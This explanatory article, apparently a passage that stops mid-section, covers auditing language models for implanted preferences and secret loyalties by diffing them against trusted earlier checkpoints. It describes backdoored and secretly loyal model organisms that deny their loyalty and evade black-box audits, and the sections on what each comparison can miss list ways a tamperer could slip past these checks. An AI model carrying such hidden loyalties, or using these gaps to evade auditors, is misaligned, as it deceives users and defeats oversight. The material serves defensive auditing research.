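# Comparing an AI model with a trusted earlier checkpoint to find an implanted preference for a person, company or state

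## What is an implanted entity preference, and why compare a model with an earlier version of itself?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An entity implant is a preference for or against one entity (a named person, organisation, product or state) that someone deliberately trains into a model, often without telling the people who will use it. One way to look for an implant is to compare the model with a copy saved before the suspected tampering and work out what has changed.

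### Training, checkpoints and the inside of a model

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but is not yet an assistant. All later training is called post-training. Developers usually begin it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many then use preference optimisation, which teaches the model which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers with a numerical score.

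During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and a few projects publish one for every stage. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) used three of these published series to follow models' favourite brands from one stage to the next.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A preference for a brand could show up in the weights, in the activations when the brand comes up, or in the probability that the model gives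 to the brand's name.

### From a favourite brand to a secret loyalty

The most serious implanted entity preferences make a model serve someone's interests. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Some loyalties are open, such as an instruction in a model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties. Hidden loyalties are designed to escape all three.

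Secret loyalties vary along two dimensions, as *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects behaviour, from a single password to every conversation. Action breadth is how far the model selects its own means, from one fixed output to whatever would help the principal in the situation. A model that is narrow on both dimensions has an ordinary backdoor, in which a set trigger produces a set response. At the opposite extreme, the attacker supplies only a goal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that this requires much more of the model, which must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, and judge when acting is worth the risk of exposure.

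Many entity implants fall well short of that. A shopping assistant trained to recommend one bank has a brand preference but no strategy. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment in which training produced a model that names the United Kingdom as its favourite country, which is far less than covertly working for the British government. Political allegiances can also be subtle. AuditBench, a public set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on, includes one that *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) says "subtly favours Russian geopolitical interests in policy analysis". A user who read one of its briefings might notice nothing, since many human analysts also lean one way or another.

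### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

In July 2025, Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its visible reasoning included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts about the conflict, and it answered "Israel". But in another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine", and when Willison asked whom "one" should support, he got a long reply with a table of arguments on both sides.

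The topic of the question also mattered. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) lists abortion and US immigration among the topics that led the model to look up Musk's views, while a question about the best type of mango did not. According to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, Grok's output on the New York mayoral election included a remark that one candidate's proposals might conflict with "Elon's vision".

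Willison got Grok to print its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation, and found no mention of Musk. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, which led it to look for Musk's views when asked for an opinion. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended". xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4 by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring independent analysis. Two days earlier, The Decoder reported, the company had also promised "a fix to the underlying model".

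That explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not check it. xAI had not yet published a system card (a document describing a model's training and testing) for Grok 4, and people noticed the habit only because the searches appeared on the screen. Nobody has established that anyone at xAI wanted it, so Grok 4 is an example of entity-conditioned behaviour, not a proven implant. Comparing checkpoints from successive stages of its training might have shown when the habit arrived, but would not have shown whether anyone intended it.

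### Why asking the model is not enough

An auditor can ask a model whom it favours, but this works only with some models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that many of their 56 models readily confessed to a hidden behaviour just after they had acquired it. A further round of training against confession made admissions rare, but the behaviour remained. The models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) similarly use a secret fact in their answers but deny having it when asked.

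Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the job to an automated investigator, a language model that could chat with each suspect at length before making ten guesses. Using only ordinary conversation, it had one right guess among the ten in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect to continue as raw text, raised this to 58.0%. That tool is a black-box method, meaning it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which read or alter the activations, did worse than the best black-box ones. Looking inside a model may therefore not be enough to find an implanted behaviour, although none of the 13 set-ups compared the suspect with its own parent. Some of the failures may also reflect weak implants. When *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench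 models, only seven showed their supposed behaviour clearly enough to pass.

The most direct evidence on loyalty to a named principal comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They built model organisms (models with a known hidden behaviour, used to test detection methods) from three sizes of the openly available Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each model favours a particular politician, and even encourages users towards extreme acts on that politician's behalf, but only when the conversation meets a certain condition. In test conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared at most 1% of the time when the conversation involved a different politician.

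Lamerton and Roger audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they used five techniques, including asking direct questions, writing the first words of the model's answer, and having the model write both sides of a conversation. This produced 150 replies per model at each level, and they counted a detection only after checking it by hand.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
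|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the activating condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the name and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

In these audits, knowing the condition but not the name produced no detections, while knowing the name but not the condition produced between five and nine in 150 replies. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were few prompts (ten for each technique, with three replies to each), but knowing the principal's name made the difference between no detections and some at all three sizes.

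Apparent confessions were unreliable as well. Models under this sort of pressure invent secret loyalties to satisfy the questioner, and a manual check confirmed only 71 of the 106 replies that an automated judge had flagged across all the models in the study. Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations over many turns, had a similar problem. At levels 1 to 3 it never triggered the loyalty. At level 5, with everything disclosed, it drew loyal behaviour from the three models in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations, but the smallest unmodified Qwen2.5-Instruct model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. Without the unmodified model for comparison, an auditor could easily have taken the three models' results as proof of an implanted loyalty.

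An auditor could test a model for loyalty to every plausible principal, but this would take many conversations and could still miss the preference. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority candidates at roughly 25, with 500 to 2,000 more if one counts every insider with access to the training systems. Lamerton and Roger note that the search has to cover each principal under each possible activating condition, with around 20 long conversations for every pair. For 25 principals and 100 conditions, that already comes to 50,000 conversations, and the right condition may not be among the 100. They conclude that white-box auditing and monitoring of the training data are probably necessary alongside black-box methods, but an outside auditor may never get access to that data.

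### What comparison adds

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* states that a model must represent a secret somewhere to act on it, and the case for looking inside a model rests on this premise. But a capable model also represents every well-known politician, company and state for innocent reasons, so an auditor who searches one model for signs of a principal will find thousands of candidates.

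Model diffing, the study of what changed between two related models, is an attempt to clear most of them away. The auditor takes the model under audit, the suspect, and a second model to compare it with, the reference, which is ideally an earlier checkpoint known to be clean. If $\theta_R$ stands for the reference's weights and $\theta_S$ for the suspect's, then

$$\theta_S = \theta_R + \Delta\theta,$$

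where $\Delta\theta$ is everything that the intervening training did. The auditor can also give both models the same text $x$ and subtract their activations at the same layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta h_\ell(x) = h_\ell^S(x) - h_\ell^R(x).$$

Subtracting the earlier checkpoint from the suspect model removes what they share and leaves what later training added. For example, if both models represent a head of state in the same way, the subtraction removes that representation. If only the suspect model connects the head of state with advice to users, that connection should remain.

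A comparison made on the wrong text can show almost no difference. Lamerton and Roger measured how far their models' next-token probabilities had moved from the parent's on ordinary chats, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v P_R(v) \log \frac{P_R(v)}{P_S(v)}$, averaged over the tokens of the replies. $P_R(v)$ and $P_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the reference and the suspect assign to token $v$, and a value of zero means identical predictions. The three main models, which were designed to stay close to their parent, scored between 0.0019 and 0.0043, so someone who compared everyday answers would have seen almost no difference. This is a reason to compare weights and activations as well as outputs, and to choose the test text with particular entities in mind.

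Diffing also assumes that the reference is clean. If the reference already has the preference, the comparison won't reveal it, because diffing shows only what differs between the two models. An earlier checkpoint is more likely to be clean, but the difference will then include more legitimate training. A base model and a finished assistant differ by all of post-training, while two neighbouring checkpoints differ by a single stage.

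The reference must also be the suspect's true ancestor. Fine-tuning starts from the reference's weights and usually changes them only a little, so a given position in a vector keeps roughly the same meaning in both models and can be subtracted meaningfully. Two models trained separately from scratch don't share these meanings, even if they behave alike, so subtracting one from the other gives mostly noise. Using a checkpoint from a different branch of the same project is a less obvious mistake. The subtraction still works, but the result mixes changes from the suspect's training with changes made on the other branch.

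Finally, the auditor must be able to tell the implant from everything else that changed, and ordinary training often changes preferences about entities. Parikh gave each checkpoint short lists of brands and measured how often it picked the brand that language models in general favour over the one they name as best known, such as Firefox over Chrome. Preference optimisation raised that share by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three series of checkpoints. The training data contained almost nothing to explain the increase. Parikh searched the 260,000 pairs of answers used for one series for requests for advice in the relevant product categories, and found only three in which the preferred answer named the favoured brand. Parikh suspects that the models that judged the answers passed on their own preferences.

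When such a change appears to happen can depend on how it is measured. For the smallest OLMo model in the study, the probabilities shifted during preference optimisation, but the answers it gave shifted later, during reinforcement learning. Some ordinary preferences also look very much like implants. If a user wants a recommendation for an AI assistant, models made by Anthropic suggest Claude 92% of the time, compared with 15% for models from other developers. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the training stage that produced this gap would show a strong shift towards Anthropic's product, whether or not anyone intended it.

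## How are two checkpoints compared through their weights, activations and outputs?

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's gives one unlabelled number per weight, or 7 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a common method for interpreting differences between checkpoints. The auditor computes a difference, reduces it to a few directions (vectors in the model's internal space), and decodes each direction into a token readout, which is a ranked list of tokens from the vocabulary. If later training taught the suspect to promote an airline, the airline's name should appear near the top of a readout. The auditor can start from the activations, the weights or the outputs, and this choice determines what access the auditor needs and which changes the auditor will miss.

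### Activations on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). The auditor gives both models the same 10,000 web texts, which have no connection to whatever the suspect learned in fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, the auditor subtracts the reference's activation from the suspect's and averages over the texts:

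$$\bar\delta_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h^S_{\ell,p}(x_n) - h^R_{\ell,p}(x_n)\right], \qquad p = 1,\dots,5.$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$th text, $N$ is 10,000, $p$ is the token position and $\ell$ is the middle layer, where Minder and colleagues expected the richest representations. Changes that vary from text to text tend to cancel in the average, leaving the shift that fine-tuning produced regardless of the text. Minder and colleagues suspect that this shift is a form of overfitting, in which a model whose training examples all concern the same subject acquires a constant bias towards that subject. Computing the average takes little compute, because an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so each model has to process just 50,000 tokens.

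The auditor now has five vectors and can interpret them in three ways.

- The logit lens multiplies a vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model normally uses to turn its final residual stream into logits. The result is a score for every token.
- Patchscope uses the model itself as the decoder. The auditor writes a prompt that repeats a few words in pairs ("tree → tree", for example) and ends in a placeholder. The auditor then replaces the activation at the placeholder with $\lambda\bar\delta$, and the model's next-token prediction shows which word it would repeat. The result depends on the scale $\lambda$, so Minder and colleagues had another language model choose the best value.
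- Steering exaggerates the change. The auditor adds $\alpha\bar\delta$ to the suspect's residual stream at every token while it answers ordinary questions, with $\alpha$ as large as possible before the text becomes incoherent.

One of the models Minder and colleagues tested had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, so nobody could have spotted the preference by reading the training data. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

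ADL requires access to the activations of both models and, for Patchscope and steering, the ability to insert vectors into a running model. Anyone with both sets of weights can do this, but a customer with ordinary chat access can't. The average also merges everything that fine-tuning added at a given position into one vector. Learned dictionaries such as crosscoders are meant to separate those changes.

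### From a direction to words

The logit lens works only if the middle of the network uses the same coordinates as the end, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that. A layer can store a concept along any direction that later layers can read. Only the last few layers have to line up with $W_U$, and the layers in between can rotate, amplify and mix what they receive. Applying the logit lens to a middle-layer vector therefore sometimes produces nonsense. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which the logit lens failed entirely on some models.

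One remedy, the tuned lens, fits a correction for each layer to make the readout match the model's final prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this still mainly estimates the next token. An auditor would rather know what effect a direction has, including on much later words.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured that effect with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. The input here is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final residual stream at the same position or any later one, $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

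$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\;t,\;t' \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}(x)}{\partial h_{\ell,t}(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $L$ is the final layer.

The averaging removes whatever use a particular prompt makes of a concept and keeps the general tendency to say it. The readout of an activation is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $\text{norm}$ is the model's final rescaling step and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives back the logit lens.

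Gurnee and colleagues built the lens to read a single model, but the same matrix can translate a difference between two models. Petrowitsch and colleagues put the direction in place of $h_\ell$ and use the reference's lens and unembedding matrix throughout. Fitting a lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, but an auditor has to do this only once for each reference. Each readout then takes one matrix multiplication. Because the lens describes the reference's later layers, the translation will be slightly wrong for the suspect if fine-tuning changed those layers substantially.

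The J-lens has faults of its own. In roughly the first third of the network its readouts are mostly noise. *R-lens* reduces this with a different rule for the backward pass, which stops errors from building up as the calculation moves back through the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, adopted that rule in the J++ lens and made another change. Some token positions contribute very noisy Jacobians, so they group similar activations into clusters, compute a separate average $J_{\ell,i}$ for each, and combine them with learned weights:

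$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_i w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

They found that the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. Learning the weights requires questions with a known intermediate step. For example, to say how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a model must first get to "heart", and a good lens should show that word. The resulting lens is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens directly.

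Translation doesn't always help. In *J-Lens*, an attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 is small and old, so this failure is limited evidence about current models. A more direct concern for ADL is that the code Petrowitsch and colleagues followed skips the first 16 positions of each prompt when fitting the lens, because activations there are atypical, while ADL reads the first five. The lens is therefore translating vectors from positions it was never fitted on, which may be partly why both Jacobian lenses gave mixed results with ADL.

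All these lenses produce single tokens, which makes it harder for an auditor to identify names. A politician's surname may be three tokens long, and the readout may contain only a fragment that also begins many other words.

### Weights, without any text

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Each part ends in a matrix that writes its result into the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices "writers", and they use "readers" for the matrices that take their input from the residual stream.

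For each writer, the auditor subtracts the reference's matrix from the suspect's and applies a singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, largest first:

$$W^S - W^R = \Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots,$$

where the numbers $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are never negative.

Suppose $m$ is the vector of hidden activations that the writer receives. The change to the writer then adds

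$$\Delta W\, m = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top m)\,u_i$$

to the residual stream. The right singular vector $v_i$ is a pattern over the hidden units, and $v_i^\top m$ measures how strongly the current activations match it. When they match, the writer adds more of the left singular vector $u_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets how much more. Only $u_i$ is a direction in the residual stream, so it is the only part that a lens can turn into words.

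The largest pieces plausibly reflect what fine-tuning taught. Each training step changes a matrix by a sum of products $g\,m^\top$, where $m$ is the matrix's input and $g$ is the error signal for its output. If thousands of examples push the model towards the same airline in similar contexts, their products point in similar directions and add up to one large piece. Unrelated examples spread their changes over many small pieces.

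The outputs of matrices that read from the residual stream are hidden units, which no lens can decode. But the right singular vectors of these matrices lie in the residual stream and show what the layer has learned to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues rank every token in the vocabulary by how closely its internal representation matches these vectors. They do this to find a backdoor's trigger rather than its effect, but the ranking also picks up other words that were common in the training prompts.

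All this requires the full weights of both models, which must have the same architecture. Decoding the writers requires no text unless the auditor has to fit a lens first.

### A worked example

Imagine a model with a residual stream of two numbers, a writer with two hidden units, and a vocabulary of three tokens: "Alder" and "Birch", which are rival banks, and "and". Its unembedding matrix and the weight difference are

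$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.30 & -0.08 \\ 0.40 & 0.06 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $W_U$ correspond to "Alder", "Birch" and "and", in that order. Each column of $\Delta W$ is the change in what one hidden unit writes. The two columns are at right angles, so their lengths, 0.5 and 0.1, are the singular values. The top direction is $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and because $v_1 = (1, 0)$, the change along it comes only from hidden unit 1.

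Suppose that the later layers transform the residual stream, on average, by

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $J u_1 = (1.5, 0.4)$. Ignoring the final normalisation, the two lenses give these scores:

| Token | Logit lens, $W_U u_1$ | Jacobian lens, $W_U J u_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Birch | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| and | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The logit lens ranks "and" first, so an auditor would probably not investigate further. The Jacobian lens ranks "Alder" first by a wide margin, because the later layers carry most of the second coordinate into the first. The effect on the output is large. If hidden unit 1 has an activation of 2 and unit 2 is inactive, the writer adds exactly $u_1$. A model that previously gave each token a probability of one third would now give "Alder" 72%, "and" 24% and "Birch" 4%.

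An SVD doesn't fix the sign of its vectors, since $u_1 v_1^\top$ equals $(-u_1)(-v_1)^\top$. The auditor therefore has to decode $-u_1$ as well, and that readout puts "Birch" first. The two lists alone don't show whether the training favoured Alder or Birch, so the auditor has to run the model and see whether hidden unit 1 is positive or negative when banks come up. ADL avoids this problem because its average difference points from the reference to the suspect.

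### Weight directions as alarms

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the left singular vectors without decoding them. They take the top 20 from each writer, or 40 per layer, and run ordinary conversations through the suspect. For every token, they compute the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between the activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values so far. When a new input falls outside the recorded range for any direction, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range.

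False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations. If new inputs resemble the old ones, the $n$th input has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%, and the measured rates were well below it.

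Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some models were fully fine-tuned, some were trained by reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback, and others were trained by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Training | Triggered prompts flagged | Triggered completions flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
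|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four models | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, one model with several triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger or a required pair | 100% | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, several triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's summary gives a detection range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the weak LoRA model. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor missed them because both are common in the ordinary chats that set its normal range. When they trained a similar model with made-up trigger words, the monitor did better but still flagged only 53% of prompts and 70% of completions, so common words can't be the whole explanation. A well-known person or company also comes up in ordinary chats, so the monitor's normal range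 may include the implanted behaviour.

They also tested models that had been trained to forget a subject. This is closer to an entity implant than responding to a rare password is, because an ordinary topic triggers the behaviour. The monitor flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter from a model made to forget the books and 95% of completions on harmful subjects from another model, but only 36% from a model made to forget hazardous biology and hacking. Removing the flagged directions from the last model's activations restored 77% of its original score on the biology test, so the directions helped cause the forgetting even though the monitor missed most instances of it.

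Two comparisons in the paper show why the method uses directions and why it needs a reference. A simpler alarm, which flagged any prompt where the two models' activations were far apart, caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts for the five poisoned-feedback models. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts with no trigger, because ordinary safety training had changed the activations on those too. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the SVD to the suspect models' weights without subtracting the reference weights. This still caught every triggered prompt for two of the five models, but for a third it caught only about 7% of them, with a false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

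The same directions can also be used for an open-ended audit. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, collected those that scored highest and lowest on each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what they had in common. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the others had one or two, and it used emoji more often when tested. All three models had at least one direction for writing prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator, although Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of OLMo's training data. A product can therefore appear among a model's main directions even when no one has claimed that the model favours it.

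Politics made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of its directions had a political summary. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour. The method may also have missed a change that did occur, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Outputs, and how often a word rises

Diff Mining requires the least access. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, give both models the same general web text and compare the logits for every possible next token $v$ after each stretch of text $x$:

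$$\Delta^v(x) = z^v_S(x) - z^v_R(x).$$

At each position they take the $K$ tokens whose logits rose the most, and then count how often each token made the list. With $N$ texts and the first $T$ positions of each, the count is

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[v \in \text{top-}K \text{ at position } t \text{ of text } n\big],$$

and the most frequent tokens form the readout. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who also ran the method, used 1,000 texts, 30 positions and a $K$ of 100. That makes 3 million places on the lists. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the changes are random, each token should appear about 20 times. A brand name that fine-tuning raised everywhere would appear 30,000 times.

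Comparing the two models' logits can expose a preference that never shows in ordinary answers. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million will still almost never appear, but its logit has risen by about 4.6. Kocher and colleagues see this sensitivity to improbable tokens as an advantage over ADL, which needs a stronger signal. The auditor needs scores for the whole vocabulary, so a service that returns only text or a few likely tokens isn't enough. The auditor doesn't need access to weights or activations, and the two models can have different architectures if they share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

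A single list mixes together everything that fine-tuning taught. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the logit increases in a table $M$, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token. They keep the $K$ largest increases in each row and set everything else to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

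$$M \approx WH.$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, meaning a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of every topic at one position. ($W$ here does not refer to the model's weights.) The analyst chooses the number of topics.

They tried this on a model fine-tuned on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another was mostly about code but also included "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents. When a preference for an entity is implanted as part of a larger fine-tune, the entity's name would ideally form its own topic, but the capitalized fragments show that document formatting can form one just as easily.

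### What each comparison can miss

ADL and Diff Mining can find only changes that affect the model on the text the auditor chose. In the worked example, if hidden unit 1 is active only when someone asks about mortgages, and the web texts never mention mortgages, then $\Delta W m$ is practically zero. The activations and outputs match the reference's on every text, although the weight difference is as large as before. Averaging makes this worse, because if a company's name appears in the first five tokens of one text in 10,000, ADL divides the activation difference there by 10,000. Different text can help. Kocher and colleagues found that multilingual text revealed behaviours that depend on the language of the question.

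ADL as published also uses only the middle layer's activations, which depend on the earlier layers but not the later ones. A preference trained only into the second half of the network would leave these activations unchanged on any text.

The weight comparison has a different gap. The total change in what a writer adds to the residual stream is

$$W^S m^S - W^R m^R = \Delta W\, m^S + W^R\,(m^S - m^R),$$

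and the decomposition covers only the first term. If training changed the readers and left the writers alone, $\Delta W$ is zero and the whole change is in the second term. Changes to the unembedding matrix escape as well, although raising one company's row in that matrix would be about the simplest brand preference imaginable. Someone who expects the audit can also reorder the hidden units, which alters the weights without altering what the model does.

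Even a genuine weight difference may contain so many other changes that auditors miss the backdoor. Auditors look at the top few directions of each matrix, but in one poisoned model that Zhong and Raghunathan examined, the twelfth direction was the one that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest. The monitor keeps 20 directions per matrix and would include it, but Petrowitsch and colleagues decode only four. In their test models, backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. They warn that if these examples were a small fraction of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the top directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training.

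A token readout is least useful when the preference has no characteristic word. A model that recommends one bank in every answer has to make the bank's name more likely, but one that favours a government by leaving that government's failures out of policy briefings may mention it no more often than before, and the words it avoids could differ in every briefing.

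## What do crosscoders and difference dictionaries add?

If fine-tuning taught a model both a new answer format and a preference for one airline, the Activation Difference Lens would combine the two changes in a single vector. Researchers use sparse dictionaries to separate such changes, which gives the auditor a list of them and the passages where each one appears.

### From the autoencoder to the crosscoder

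A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a number $f_j(x) \ge 0$ for each dictionary entry $j$, and its decoder multiplies that number by the entry's direction $d_j$ and adds up the results:

$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. Researchers call each entry a latent and say that it fires when $f_j(x)$ is above zero. Training discourages the SAE from using many latents at once, which tends to give each latent a recognisable meaning. To find that meaning, people read the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. One latent might fire on a politician's name and another on requests for a summary.

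If an auditor trained a separate SAE on each model, the two dictionaries would have different entries in a different order. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows concepts across pretraining checkpoints, gives this as the reason for using a joint dictionary, or crosscoder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They trace the idea of model diffing to an OpenAI team in 2018 and compare it to how programmers review software by looking only at what changed.

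A crosscoder has one encoder, which reads both models' activations on the same text, and a separate decoder for each model. With $R$ for the reference and $S$ for the suspect,

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^R \cdot h^R(x) + e_j^S \cdot h^S(x) + c_j\big),$$

$$\hat h^R(x) = b^R + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^R, \qquad \hat h^S(x) = b^S + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^S.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $e_j^R$ and $e_j^S$ are the encoder's learned weights, and $c_j$ is a constant. Each latent therefore fires equally for both models but can stand for a different vector in each. Training minimises

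$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^R - \hat h^R\|^2 + \|h^S - \hat h^S\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\,\big(\|d_j^R\| + \|d_j^S\|\big).$$

The first two terms measure the crosscoder's error in reconstructing each model's activation. The last term is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents in use, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors instead of joining them into one vector and taking its length, and this makes latents specialise in one model. Suppose a latent has a decoder of length 1 for the suspect and a nearly useless one of length 0.1 for the reference. The nearly useless decoder adds 0.1 to the sum of the lengths, but it would add only about 0.005 to the length of the joined vector, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$. Training with the sum therefore pushes that decoder towards zero much more strongly.

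The auditor can then sort latents by relative decoder norm. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define it as

$$\rho_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^S\| - \|d_j^R\|}{\max(\|d_j^S\|, \|d_j^R\|)}\right).$$

A value of 1 means only the suspect uses the latent, 0 means only the reference does, and 0.5 means the two vectors are equally long. Minder and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to the suspect above 0.9, exclusive to the reference below 0.1, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6.

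Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model behind it. Out of a million latents, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. Most of these had no obvious meaning. Each shared latent's two decoder vectors nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents they were unrelated or opposed. The researchers suspected that the finished model was using those old concepts in a new way.

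### Why many "exclusive" latents are not exclusive

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on two public models, Gemma 2 2B base and its chat version, and found that the L1 penalty produces false exclusives in two ways.

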